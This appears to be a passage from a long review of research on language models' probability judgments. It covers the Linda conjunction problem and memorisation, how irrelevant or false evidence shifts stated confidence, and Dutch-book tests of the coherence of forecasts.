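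The chatbots' explanations are better evidence than their scores that they remembered the Linda problem. Both chatbots mentioned the conjunction rule or the conjunction fallacy in 98.5% of their answers about Linda and in none of their answers about Mary. Many correct answers about Mary relied on poor reasons, such as that waitressing is a common job. The researchers judged that only 19.1% of ChatGPT's answers about Mary used reasoning consistent with probability theory. In one answer, Gemini called the Linda problem a classic example of the conjunction fallacy but still committed the fallacy by choosing the feminist bank teller.

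Performance also depended on the format of the Linda problem. When Peruchini and Teixeira asked for a ranking of eight statements about Linda instead of a choice between two, ChatGPT correctly ranked "bank teller" above "feminist bank teller" in 55.9% of trials, and Gemini did so in 16.2%.

Memory of the Linda problem can also affect answers when the problem serves only as an example. Jiang and colleagues showed each model a solved problem, either Linda's or a similar one about a man called Bob, before asking a new one. Most models did worse after the Bob example. Llama 3 70B answered 253 of 500 new problems correctly after the Linda example but not after the Bob example, and only 18 the other way around. GPT-4o showed no such difference when it answered directly, but did when asked to think step by step.

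The researchers attribute the drop to the name "Linda", but they changed much more than the name. In the Bob problem, Bob is an environmentalist, and the options are that he works for a renewable energy company, or that he works there and belongs to an environmental group. Both parts of the longer option fit him, whereas "bank teller" does not fit Linda. The Bob problem also lists the longer option first. So the result shows that the classic puzzle is a more helpful example than an unfamiliar one, but not which of its features helps.

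Language models are generally better at producing text that is common in their training data. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30, just as the conjunction rule is no harder to apply to Mary than to Linda.

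A model that recalls a solution may also give it when it no longer applies. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words in each to make the answer obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. In the easy version there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can pair off and all turn maroon.

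OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 86.7% of the original puzzles but only 59.8% of the easy versions. In 22 of the 97 easy versions, it wrongly gave a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's. The later model o3 had a smaller gap, solving 87.6% of the original puzzles and 74.2% of the easy versions.

To test whether the familiar wording caused the failures, the researchers rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting but the same logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. All the models they tested did better on the rewritten versions. Accuracy for o1 rose from 50% to 59%, so familiarity explains some of its failures but not all.

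The Linda problem could hide the same kind of mistake. Suppose the options were "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is active in the feminist movement". Neither option includes the other, so the conjunction rule doesn't determine which is more likely, and her past makes the second a sensible choice. A model that repeats the famous solution would choose the bank teller. Test sets should therefore include some problems to which the rule doesn't apply, so that a model can't score well by always choosing the shorter or duller option.

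### The same model, right 500 times and wrong 500 times

The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar problems is most extreme in a study of Jev, a TypeSafe model that makes quick decisions for other software. Jev returns a probability for each option it is given, rather than writing text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested it in autumn 2026 on an original conjunction problem and an edited version, 500 times each. It got the original right every time and the edited version wrong every time.

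Jev also gave its wrong answers very high confidence scores. Its confidence score for a choice between two options is 2p − 1, where p is the probability it gives to the option it rates more likely, so a 50–50 split scores 0. On the edited problem, Jev gave the wrong option an average probability of more than 97%, and its average confidence was about 95%.

In both versions, the model compares the statement that a person has a certain occupation with the statement that the person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group. The paper only outlines the edit and doesn't print the new wording, so it doesn't show how well the activist group fits the new description.

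The reported results give little support to an explanation based on coherence. Both problems combine an occupation with activism. If Jev simply chose the more coherent story, it should also have failed on the original Linda problem, where the activism fits the description very well. Familiarity explains the difference better, although Imperatrice and colleagues note that their result does not prove that Jev memorized the original. Coherence may still explain why Jev chose the longer option once the problem was unfamiliar, but testing that would require a second edited version with an activity that does not fit the description.

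The researchers also gave Jev short trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, including three they adapted from published ones. Jev answered every question correctly in all 500 trials. Unfamiliar wording therefore does not always cause failure, and Jev's trouble with the edited problem seems to be related to conjunctions.

Asking the same question 500 times measures precisely how Jev answers it, but the edited version is still only one problem. In a more informative follow-up with 30 new scenarios, Jev chose the wrong option in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always wrong in nine scenarios and always right in eleven. Accuracy also depended on the order of the options, averaging 40% when the longer statement came first and 52% when it came second. In two scenarios, reversing the order took accuracy from 0% to 100%.

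The 30 scenarios differed in how plausible the added event was, as a test of coherence requires. But they also differed in topic, wording, grammatical quality and language, and the paper doesn't report the error rate by plausibility. Coherence could have affected the error rate, but we can't tell from the published averages.

### Asking for each probability separately

When both statements appear in the same prompt, a model can detect that one contains the other. Asking for the probability of each in separate prompts removes that cue and gives numbers that researchers can check against the rules of probability.

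Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half of them about the weather on a random day in England in 2025 and half about politics, technology and society. For each pair, they asked for the probability of each event alone and of combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B". They then combined the answers in sums that must equal zero if the answers obey the rules of probability. Two of these are:

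$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.5, the chance of cold is 0.4, and the chance of both is 0.2. The chance of cold without rain is then 0.2, and the chance of rain or cold is 0.7. The first sum is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.7 = 0, and the second is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.

In Costello and Watts's noise model, noise pulls a judge's answers towards the middle of the scale. With an error rate of 0.1, each true probability P becomes 0.1 + 0.8P on average. The five average answers are then 0.5 for rain, 0.42 for cold, 0.26 for both, 0.26 for cold without rain and 0.66 for rain or cold. The first sum is still zero, because 0.5 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.66 = 0. The second is 0.5 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.1.

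The two sums differ because the pull adds 0.1 to every term. In the first sum, two terms are added and two subtracted, so the extra amounts cancel. The second has one more plus sign than minus signs, so it comes out at 0.1, and a sum with two more would come out at 0.2. People's answers show this pattern, as did those of all four models. The larger model in each family came closer to zero, but none reached it.

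The pattern could also come from a habit of giving middling numbers, an explanation Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge for people. A judge who answered 0.5 to every question would get zero for the first sum and a positive number, 0.5, for the second. The models' answers did vary, but a strong habit of this kind would push their sums in the same direction.

Zhu and Griffiths prefer another account, in which a judge combines a few imagined cases with a prior, an assumption made before seeing any cases. A prior centred on one half pulls estimates toward one half, just as noise does. They argue that training a model to predict the next token may lead to something similar, but say the models' answers can't be used to tell this account from the noise model.

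None of this involves story coherence. Some pairs, such as icy and snowy, fit together better than others, such as freezing and humid, but the researchers report averages over all the pairs. A pull towards the middle could still make detailed stories seem too likely. In the example above, a true probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, while a true probability of 0.01 becomes 0.108. Each added detail makes a story less probable, so the pull would inflate estimates more for longer stories, whether or not their parts fit together. But the pull keeps the averages in the right order, so something else must explain a reversal in the averages.

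Tests that only check which of two confidence ratings is larger can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Saturation had this effect on verbalized confidence in Matta and colleagues' two-step questions, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. A model that writes "95%" every time passes because it never rates the whole question above its second step. But if it is 95% sure of the director and 95% sure of the birthplace given the director, it should be only about 90% sure of getting both steps right.

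Chance could also account for part of the 31% violation rate for sampling confidence in that study. With 16 answers to each question, the share that agree changes in steps of about 6 percentage points. If the true share were 50% for both the whole question and its second step, the whole question would score higher by chance about 43% of the time. If coherence caused violations, they would be more common when the two steps fit together well, but the test did not vary how well the steps fit.

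### What the tests say about confidence in ordinary use

People who ask a chatbot how likely something is usually describe only one version of events. An investigator might ask how likely it is that a warehouse's owner burned it down for the insurance money, without also asking about arson in general. The probability the model gives the detailed theory alone is then what matters. A model that ranks the two claims correctly when they appear together could still give arson a 30% probability in one conversation and the insurance theory 40% in another.

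A right answer to the Linda problem is weak evidence that a model's everyday confidence is sound, because the model may have recalled the solution. Even if it worked out the answer, the side-by-side format made the conjunction rule easier to notice. Success on many new stories, with the questions asked separately, would be much stronger evidence. Even then, researchers should check that the model's stated probabilities vary enough for a violation to be possible.

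Failures are harder to interpret. Ku and colleagues warn that the phrasing of a question can keep a model from showing an ability it has. For example, GPT-4o failed at least 90% of the problems with fitting details, but almost none after seeing three solved ones. It could apply the conjunction rule, but did not when given only the question. Users don't put solved probability problems before their ordinary questions, so an ability that depends on such examples is of little help to them.

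A wrong choice also doesn't show how far confidence has moved. GPT-3.5 chose the artist who likes to read 18 times out of 20, but its separate probabilities for the two options, had someone asked for them, might have differed by one percentage point or by thirty. The model may not have been judging probability at all, since "which is more likely?" can be read as a request for the better description. Some psychologists make the same objection to the human results.

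The size of the error matters less when software acts directly on Jev's choice. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if Jev gives one option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. A probability of more than 97% on the wrong statement would lead such a system to act on the error without a human check.

These results provide limited evidence about current chatbots. Apart from Jev and the model that Matta and colleagues tested, almost all the models in the conjunction tests date from 2023 and 2024. Jev is recent, but it does not write out its reasoning, and the models that reasoned before answering did better on the café scene.

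An experimenter could measure the effect of coherence on confidence by asking a model, in separate conversations, for the probability of three claims: that a fire was arson, that it was arson by an owner who was short of money, and that it was arson by an owner who had an umbrella. The two added details should be about equally probable. If the model's average answers over many such stories were 20%, 26% and 19%, it would be more confident because the first detail fits the story. If they were 20%, 26% and 26%, both details would have raised its confidence equally, so coherence would not be the reason.

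## Irrelevant, wrong and detailed text in the evidence

People often give a chatbot a document along with a question, and many chatbots search for passages before they answer. This extra text is part of the evidence, so confidence may rightly rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the text's likelihood ratio. Researchers have tested how models respond to such text by asking them the same factual questions with different accompanying texts. The researchers already know the answers, unlike the outcomes of pending forecasts, so they can compare the change in confidence with the change in accuracy.

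### One question with seven kinds of support

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, took science questions from a dataset called SciQ, trivia questions from TriviaQA and school maths problems from GSM8K. Each question comes with a text that supports the right answer, such as a textbook paragraph or a worked solution. The researchers asked each question without any text, with the original text and with five altered texts:

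| Text | How the researchers made it | Change in confidence expected from Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Left it as it was | Rise |
| Incomplete | Removed about half of the sentences | Smaller rise |
| Irrelevant | Used the text for another question in the same dataset | None |
| Conflicting | Replaced every sentence with a false one on the same topic | Fall |
| Contradictory | Kept the original and added false versions of half its sentences | Smaller rise |
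| Coincidental | Had a model write an account that reaches the right answer by luck | Little or none |

The formal predictions in the study cover only supporting, opposing and irrelevant evidence. The other rows follow from the same reasoning.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. For verbalized confidence, the prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The researchers also measured token confidence and sampling confidence. All the prompts asked for a short answer with no explanation, so the models could not work through the maths problems step by step, and GPT-3.5 got only 7.8% of them right.

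A weakness of the design is that each model rated its own answer, which could change with the text, whereas Bayes' rule describes how the probability of a fixed claim should change. If a model answers "copper" without a passage and "zinc" with one, the two ratings are about different claims.

### Irrelevant text usually lowered confidence

This table gives average verbalized confidence, followed by accuracy, both in percent:

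| Model and questions | No text | Original | Irrelevant | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 85.1 / 67.0 | 94.3 / 84.1 | 71.4 / 53.0 | 82.7 / 57.2 |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 82.7 / 84.6 | 92.2 / 87.9 | 69.0 / 69.8 | 79.7 / 70.2 |
| GPT-3.5, maths | 74.0 / 7.8 | 99.8 / 95.1 | 76.5 / 6.6 | 93.1 / 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, science | 92.5 / 73.0 | 98.6 / 91.5 | 86.1 / 70.0 | 87.5 / 67.5 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 91.5 / 94.0 | 93.3 / 96.0 | 87.8 / 93.5 | 86.6 / 86.0 |
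| GPT-4o, maths | 92.4 / 24.0 | 99.1 / 97.0 | 89.0 / 19.5 | 88.3 / 16.5 |

The original text raised confidence every time, as it should. Irrelevant text lowered it in five of the six comparisons, which is evidence against the idea that any added detail makes a model more confident. Token confidence fell in all six comparisons and sampling confidence fell in five.

Much of GPT-3.5's fall in confidence may have been appropriate. On the science questions, irrelevant text lowered confidence by 13.7 points and accuracy by 14 points, so the gap between them stayed at about 18 points. Ideally the text would not have changed the model's answers, but once it had made them worse, lower confidence in them was reasonable.

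The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. Models were asked for the probability that the guess was correct "based on the given evidence", which could lead them to give unsupported answers a low number. Kim and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and its results fit this explanation well. On the science questions, irrelevant text cut its verbalized confidence from 93.0% to 55.4%, although accuracy hardly changed (65% and 66%) and token confidence fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. The wording can't fully explain the GPT models' results, because their token confidence also fell when they were not asked for a probability.

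In a further test, the researchers took the irrelevant text from a different dataset, so a science question might come with the solution to a maths problem. Confidence and accuracy moved back towards their levels without any text. Irrelevant text from the same field therefore lowered confidence more than text from an unrelated field. If a loose fit with the subject were enough to make a model more confident, text from the same field should have raised confidence instead.

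Irrelevant details can also make people less sure, by weakening the influence of the real evidence on their judgment. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) describes a more extreme response, in which people often returned to exactly 50% after reading uninformative clues presented as a story. Uninformative detail raised confidence in the Linda problem, but the human research doesn't predict that it always will.

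### Wrong solutions could raise confidence

The conflicting texts for the maths problems were wrong worked solutions. They raised GPT-3.5's verbalized confidence from 74.0% to 93.1%, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The other two measures rose even more, from 21.8% to 73.8% for token confidence and from 42.2% to 83.8% for sampling confidence.

The results differed for the other models. GPT-4o's verbalized confidence fell by about 4 points, while its token and sampling confidence each rose by about 2. Gemini's verbalized confidence fell from 98.7% to 55.2%, but its token confidence rose from 82.6% to 90.7%, so neither measure alone would have shown how the other changed.

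On the science and trivia questions, false passages lowered both GPT models' verbalized confidence by 2 to 5 points. A likely reason is that the models could already answer many of these questions, so the passage contradicted what they had learned. They could rarely solve the maths problems without writing out the steps, so they rarely had a correct answer for a wrong solution to contradict.

Kim and colleagues report that conflicting text had no significant effect on verbalized confidence overall (p = 0.99). Their test used only six pairs of averages, one for each combination of model and dataset, and GPT-3.5's rise of 19 points on maths almost exactly cancelled smaller falls in the other five.

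They also varied how many sentences of each solution were false. For GPT-3.5, confidence hardly responded:

| False sentences in the solution | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| 30% | 96.1% | 77.2% |
| 50% | 95.6% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 94.9% | 26.7% |
| All | 93.1% | 2.3% |

Accuracy fell by 93 points and confidence by less than 7. This is strong evidence that GPT-3.5's confidence did not follow the truth of the solution, but much weaker evidence that it followed coherence. A mixture of true and false steps should be least coherent, so if confidence followed coherence, it might be lowest in the middle of the table and rise again when every sentence is false. GPT-3.5's confidence did not rise again. GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 85.2% with 80% false sentences to 88.2% with all of them false, but on 200 problems that could be chance. It is also unclear whether the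 fully false solutions were consistent.

### Contradictions hardly lowered it

The contradictory texts are a more direct test of coherence, because they keep the original evidence and add sentences that contradict it. On the science questions, GPT-3.5's verbalized confidence was 94.3% with the original text and 94.5% with the contradictions added. GPT-4o's was 98.6% and 97.7%. When the researchers added a false version of every sentence, confidence was 95.0% for GPT-3.5 and 96.3% for GPT-4o. Contradictions lowered confidence noticeably only on the maths problems, by 3 to 5 points.

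Saturation can't explain this, because scores near 100% have plenty of room to fall. The models' confidence did not depend much on whether the passage contradicted itself. That counts against the hypothesis, but it isn't careful use of evidence either, because a source that contradicts itself is usually less trustworthy. In this case, though, the models still usually found the right answer, and their accuracy on the science questions stayed within about one point of its level with the original text.

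### Detailed evidence and general evidence

To test the effect of detail, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o write two pieces of evidence for the answer to each science question, one highly specific and one general. One question is about the origin of soils containing certain aluminium and silicon compounds, and the answer is volcanic ash. The specific version describes geochemical analyses of soil samples from volcanic regions that confirm this origin. The general version mentions that soil science literature often associates such compounds with volcanic ash.

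Both GPT models had higher verbalized confidence with detailed evidence but higher accuracy with general evidence. Exact figures are available for Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose verbalized confidence rose from 94.4% with general evidence to 97.6% with detailed evidence, while its accuracy fell from 87.0% to 79.5%. Its token confidence rose by only half a point, and its sampling confidence fell slightly.

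This result supports the hypothesis less well than it appears to, because the added detail carries some information. Both versions contain the answer, but a laboratory analysis that confirms it is better evidence than a remark that many books associate the two, so some increase in confidence was justified. The versions also differ in how certain they sound. "Confirming" is stronger than "often associated", and a model might respond to that difference instead of to the detail.

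The fall in accuracy is harder to justify, since better evidence should not lead to worse answers. The researchers suggest that the extra information made the answer harder to pick out. The scoring method may also have contributed. An answer counted as right if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer, so a model that copied a technical phrase from the detailed version could be marked wrong.

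Other features of the evidence affected confidence more than detail did. When the researchers varied the source, Gemini's verbalized confidence was 98.1% for evidence from an authoritative source and 82.2% for evidence from an anonymous or amateur one. Its accuracy was nearly the same, at 86.5% and 85.5%.

The coincidental texts show that vivid detail does not always raise verbalized confidence. In one, someone at a trivia night blurts out "hemoglobin" because it sounds scientific, after overhearing a conversation about iron supplements at the gym. These stories contain the right answer, so GPT-3.5's accuracy on science questions rose from 67.0% to 85.4%. Its verbalized confidence was 83.5%, slightly lower than with no text, but its token confidence rose from 67.1% to 78.5%, about as high as with the textbook passage. The poor quality of the source apparently had some effect on verbalized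 confidence but none on token confidence.

### The same passage with a different answer

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) took documents that answer trivia questions and had GPT-4o replace each mention of the right answer with a plausible wrong one. The rest of the text stayed the same, so the false version should read almost as coherently as the true one. They also paired each question with an irrelevant passage from another question.

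They compared confidence across these passages in four small open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. The models answered 82 to 89% of questions correctly with the true passage and 30 to 36% with the false one. Yet their stated confidence was higher with the true passage on only 19.9% of questions when they rated an answer they had just given, and on 21.4% when they rated their confidence before answering.

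The study counted ties as failures, and these models often gave the same high number to different answers, so a figure near 20% does not mean that they preferred the false passage on the other 80%. If the two ratings were equal on 60% of questions and the rest split evenly, the result would be 20%. The study therefore shows that stated confidence was rarely higher with the true passage, but not that it tended to be higher with the false one.

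A reader who doesn't know the answer can't detect the swap and should be equally confident with either passage. But these models had answered 44 to 71% of the questions correctly without any passage, so they often had reason to doubt the false one. Their stated confidence seldom reflected this, as we would expect if confidence depended on how well the passage appears to support the answer, whether or not the passage is true. Testing coherence itself would also require presenting the same facts in a disjointed passage.

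The models did better with irrelevant passages. They were more confident with the true passage than with an irrelevant one on 65.9% of questions when they rated their own answers, and on 78.6% when they rated their confidence before answering.

Liu, Jain and colleagues also measured the probability that each model assigned to the *right* answer, which was higher with the true passage than with the false one on 84.8% of questions. Computing that probability requires knowing the right answer, so the result does not show that token confidence would warn a user about a false passage. A score computed from the models' internal activations needs no answer key, and it was higher with the true passage on 79.2% of questions. The activations therefore contained some information about the difference that the models' stated confidence did not reflect.

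### Irrelevant text beside a good answer

Irrelevant text has a different effect when the prompt also contains a good passage. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that retrieve several passages before answering. They gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage that supports the right answer, either alone or with two others that were irrelevant, on the same topic but unhelpful, or in support of a wrong answer.

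Both irrelevant and unhelpful passages consistently raised average verbalized confidence, even though the good passage stayed the same. They also made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Irrelevant passages lowered AUROC by 8.6% for the Llama model and 15.7% for the DeepSeek model. Passages on the same topic lowered it less, by 4.6% and 10.7%.

This comes close to the watchman's sandwich, and confidence moved in the direction the hypothesis predicts. But passages on the same topic and irrelevant passages both raised confidence. If coherence were the reason, only those on the same topic should have raised it. The cause may therefore be the amount of text rather than how well it fits. Passages that supported a wrong answer barely changed confidence, although they increased calibration error the most.

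*Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that adding retrieved passages made models more accurate overall but less likely to abstain from answering when they should.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, reported higher confidence when they added irrelevant text to its prompt. They had the model solve maths problems and saved its reasoning. They then cut the last 64 tokens of that reasoning, inserted a request for a confidence rating, and repeated this with different amounts of Shakespeare at the start of the prompt. The model rated the same reasoning each time, so a change in its answer could not explain a change in its rating.

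With no Shakespeare, the model gave its highest rating, "almost certain", to 62.0% of the solutions. The share rose to 68.0% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare, about a paragraph, and to 90.4% with 16,000 tokens. It was 78.4% when the conversation contained an earlier, unrelated maths problem instead of the Shakespeare.

The change in confidence is smaller than these shares suggest. The model nearly always chose one of the top two ratings, which stood for probabilities of 80–90% and 90–100%. If the extra 28.4% of solutions moved up by one rating, average confidence rose by about 3 percentage points. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model usually chose 98 or 99, and the share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, an average increase of about a twentieth of a point. The increase was consistent and statistically significant, but its practical size is hard to judge because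 the ratings were already near the top of the scale.

Coherence can't explain the rise, because a scene from *Coriolanus* doesn't fit a geometry problem. The researchers suggest that the model's confidence ratings are unreliable when a prompt differs from its training data. This matters for tests of detail, because lengthening a prompt with irrelevant text can raise confidence slightly.

### Missing and competing evidence in medical cases

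Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, tested the effects of missing and conflicting evidence with 45 invented patients, whose memory problems came from either probable Alzheimer's disease or depression. The symptoms favoured one diagnosis strongly, favoured one moderately, or favoured neither. In some cases all the signs agreed, some included signs of the other condition, and some left out useful information such as test results. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, received each case in three prompt formats and gave a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 100.

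Confidence rose with the strength of the evidence. Nazzal found that, after adjusting for evidence strength, missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points, while conflicting information had practically no effect (a fall of 0.1 points, p = 0.94).

The model's average confidence was 81% in the clear cases, 77% in the conflicting ones and 71% in those with missing information. Conflict lowered confidence, but only as much as the weaker balance of evidence would predict. Under Bayes' rule, no further drop is needed, because if one symptom doubles the odds of Alzheimer's and another halves them, the odds end up where they started. The rule doesn't clearly justify the extra drop for missing information, though that may be sensible caution. Nazzal set the strength of each symptom by judgment and not from patient data, so the adjustment for the balance of evidence is approximate.

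The clearest failure was in patients with moderate signs of Alzheimer's and some signs of depression. Only 44.4% of the model's diagnoses for these patients were correct, but its average confidence was 72.8%. When all the signs agreed, it diagnosed every moderate Alzheimer's case correctly, with 85.0% confidence. The conflicting signs therefore lowered accuracy by about 56 points but confidence by only about 12. This result comes from nine answers about only three patients, so one or two unusual cases could account for most of it.

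Overall the model was underconfident, with 78.4% confidence and 93.5% accuracy on the cases that had a correct diagnosis. The newer GPT-5.5 got all of them right with an average confidence of 78.6%. Because it made no errors, the test can't show whether its confidence would have been lower on a wrong answer.

Larger studies of retrieved passages also find that models handle missing evidence better than misleading evidence. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites work by Setiawan in which small models followed an instruction to abstain when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A model can detect missing evidence from the text alone, but it can recognise a false passage only by comparing it with something else.

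### What a clean test would hold fixed

The experiments suggest that added text tends to raise a model's confidence when it supplies an answer, true or false, or when it appears beside a good passage or a nearly finished solution. It tends to lower confidence when it is irrelevant and the prompt contains nothing better. Most of the models tested were small or older. No experiment has shown that confidence rises because the parts of a text fit together, since the added text also differed in length, truth, source or strength.

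A clean test would compare details that fit together with equally long details that don't, none of which bear on the claim. For the warehouse fire, the three versions might be:

| Version | Text added to the report |
|---|---|
| Bare | None |
| Linked details | The watchman was eating a cheese sandwich. He had bought it at the station because he had missed dinner. |
| Unlinked details | The watchman was eating a cheese sandwich. A clerk had bought a stamp at the station because she had missed the post. |

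The linked details form a small story, while the unlinked ones are just as ordinary but describe two different people. Tversky and Kahneman did the same thing when they gave the age to Mr G. instead of Mr F.

The experimenter should name the claim, for example by asking for the probability that an electrical fault caused the fire. The model could change its answer between versions in most of the experiments above, and naming the claim prevents this. Half of the prompts should ask for the probability that something else caused the fire. If the linked details raised both probabilities, the model would be giving higher numbers in general rather than favouring either cause.

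All the informative evidence should stay the same word for word, including its source and how certain it sounds. The number of passages should also stay the same, as in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), which supplies five passages whether the evidence is good, missing or misleading. The prompt should introduce the added text the same way each time. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), which tested models on questions about images, irrelevant text usually changed more answers when the prompt presented it as possibly related to the image.

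The details must also have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that they are equally common whatever the cause of the fire. One way to ensure this is to collect accounts of fires with known causes and add the sandwich to a random half of them. A model might still have reason to think the detail matters, so independent readers should also check that it is irrelevant. The model's confidence in the bare version should be near 50%, so that it has room to rise or fall.

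Finally, the test needs enough stories. If the changes in sampling confidence that Matta and colleagues saw after rewording questions, 16.3 points on average, follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation σ is about 20 points. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of size δ, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

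By this calculation, detecting an effect of 3 points, about the size of Gemini's response to detailed evidence, requires roughly 350 pairs of stories, while an effect of 10 points requires about 30.

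## Probability forecasts made from stories

A set of forecasts can be checked for contradictions before the events happen, even though its accuracy can't. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured such contradictions by calculating how much a bettor could win from a model without risk. They also tested whether irrelevant remarks from the user make the contradictions worse.

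### Bets that can't lose

If a model gives an event a 60% chance, its forecast implies that 60 cents is a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets at such prices that guarantees a profit for the person betting against the model.

In the earlier example, a model gives 60% to an electrical fault as the sole cause of the warehouse fire and 60% to arson. A bettor sells the model one ticket on each cause. Each ticket costs 60 cents and pays $1 if its cause is correct, so the bettor collects $1.20. At most one ticket can win, so the bettor pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents. If the probabilities had been 60% and 40%, the bettor would have collected only $1 and might have had to pay it all out.

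The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem that if a set of betting prices breaks the rules of probability, some combination of bets, called a Dutch book, guarantees a loss to one side. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that prices that obey the rules allow no Dutch book. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposed using this result to test and train language models, since the test doesn't require knowing what happened.

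With two forecasts the winning bets are easy to find, but with fourteen a computer has to search for them. Andrews and Sarkar define the guaranteed profit as:

$$\text{profit} = \max_{|b_1| + \cdots + |b_n| \le 1} \; \min_{j} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i \, (M_{ij} - p_i)$$

p_i is the model's probability for event i, and b_i is the number of $1 tickets the bettor buys on it, with a negative number for tickets sold. M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome j. The minimum is the profit in the bettor's worst outcome, and the maximum is the highest such profit that any allowed set of bets can guarantee. The limit on the total number of tickets stops the bettor from multiplying the profit by betting more. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

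In the fire example, the best strategy is to sell half a ticket on each cause, which guarantees a profit of 10 cents. The smallest correction that makes the two forecasts consistent lowers both from 60% to 50%, a change of 10 percentage points. The guaranteed profit always equals the largest change that this smallest correction makes to any one forecast, so a profit of 10 cents means that at least one forecast has to move by at least 10 points.

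### Stock forecasts with a remark from the user

Andrews and Sarkar gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns, without the company's name, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session.

In one case, a model gave a stock a 40.00% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. If tickets pay $1 and are priced at these probabilities, a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range makes 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

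The average profit for 15 models, over 100 combinations of stock and date, ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts therefore needed corrections of about 0.2 percentage points, and Mistral Small 3.2's about 20 points. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent and almost always wrong.

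For the test of irrelevant remarks, the researchers used only GPT-OSS-120B. Before the question, they inserted a note from the person requesting the forecast. In the seven versions, this person:

- had drunk coffee that morning
- had a phone battery at 70%
- had invested about 10% of their savings in the company
- was scared about what the stock might do
- loved gambling and taking big risks
- felt really optimistic
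- knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%

At least six of the seven notes significantly increased the guaranteed profit. The gut-feeling and optimism notes had the largest effects, and Andrews and Sarkar report that irrelevant details can increase incoherence by an order of magnitude. Such an increase would raise the profit from 0.0021 to roughly 0.02, or corrections of about 2 percentage points. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation is not the main source of its incoherence.

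A small pull towards the number in the note could produce an effect of this size. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance that a return falls in some range and a 70% chance that it doesn't. If the gut feeling of 70% in the note raises the first answer to 34% and doesn't change the second, the two add up to 104%, and a bettor can make 2 cents by selling half a ticket on each.

Some of the notes might be informative, since an optimistic investor might know something about the company. But good news that makes a rise more probable must make the absence of a rise less probable by the same amount. Every question within a version came with the same note, so even an informative note wouldn't justify the contradictions.

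A comparison between prompts with *different* notes would be harder to interpret. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proves that even a perfectly trained text predictor can give one claim different probabilities in different contexts. If claims written in one style are true 60% of the time in the training text and claims in another style 40% of the time, the predictor will learn to use the style as evidence. A bettor could then buy a bet on the claim at 40 cents and sell it at 60, even though each price is reasonable in its context.

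Relevant text also made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Naming the company increased the guaranteed profit slightly, and adding a real news headline about it increased the profit much more. Asking about all 14 events in one query removed nearly all the incoherence, but most users ask one question at a time.

Forecasts were less coherent for questions about combinations of events, which resemble the linked steps of a story. When the researchers asked about two stocks and added questions such as whether both would rise sharply, the bettor's average profit increased by 0.0024. Because more questions give a bettor more opportunities, the researchers also compared question sets of equal size. Sets with closer logical links between the events still produced more incoherence.

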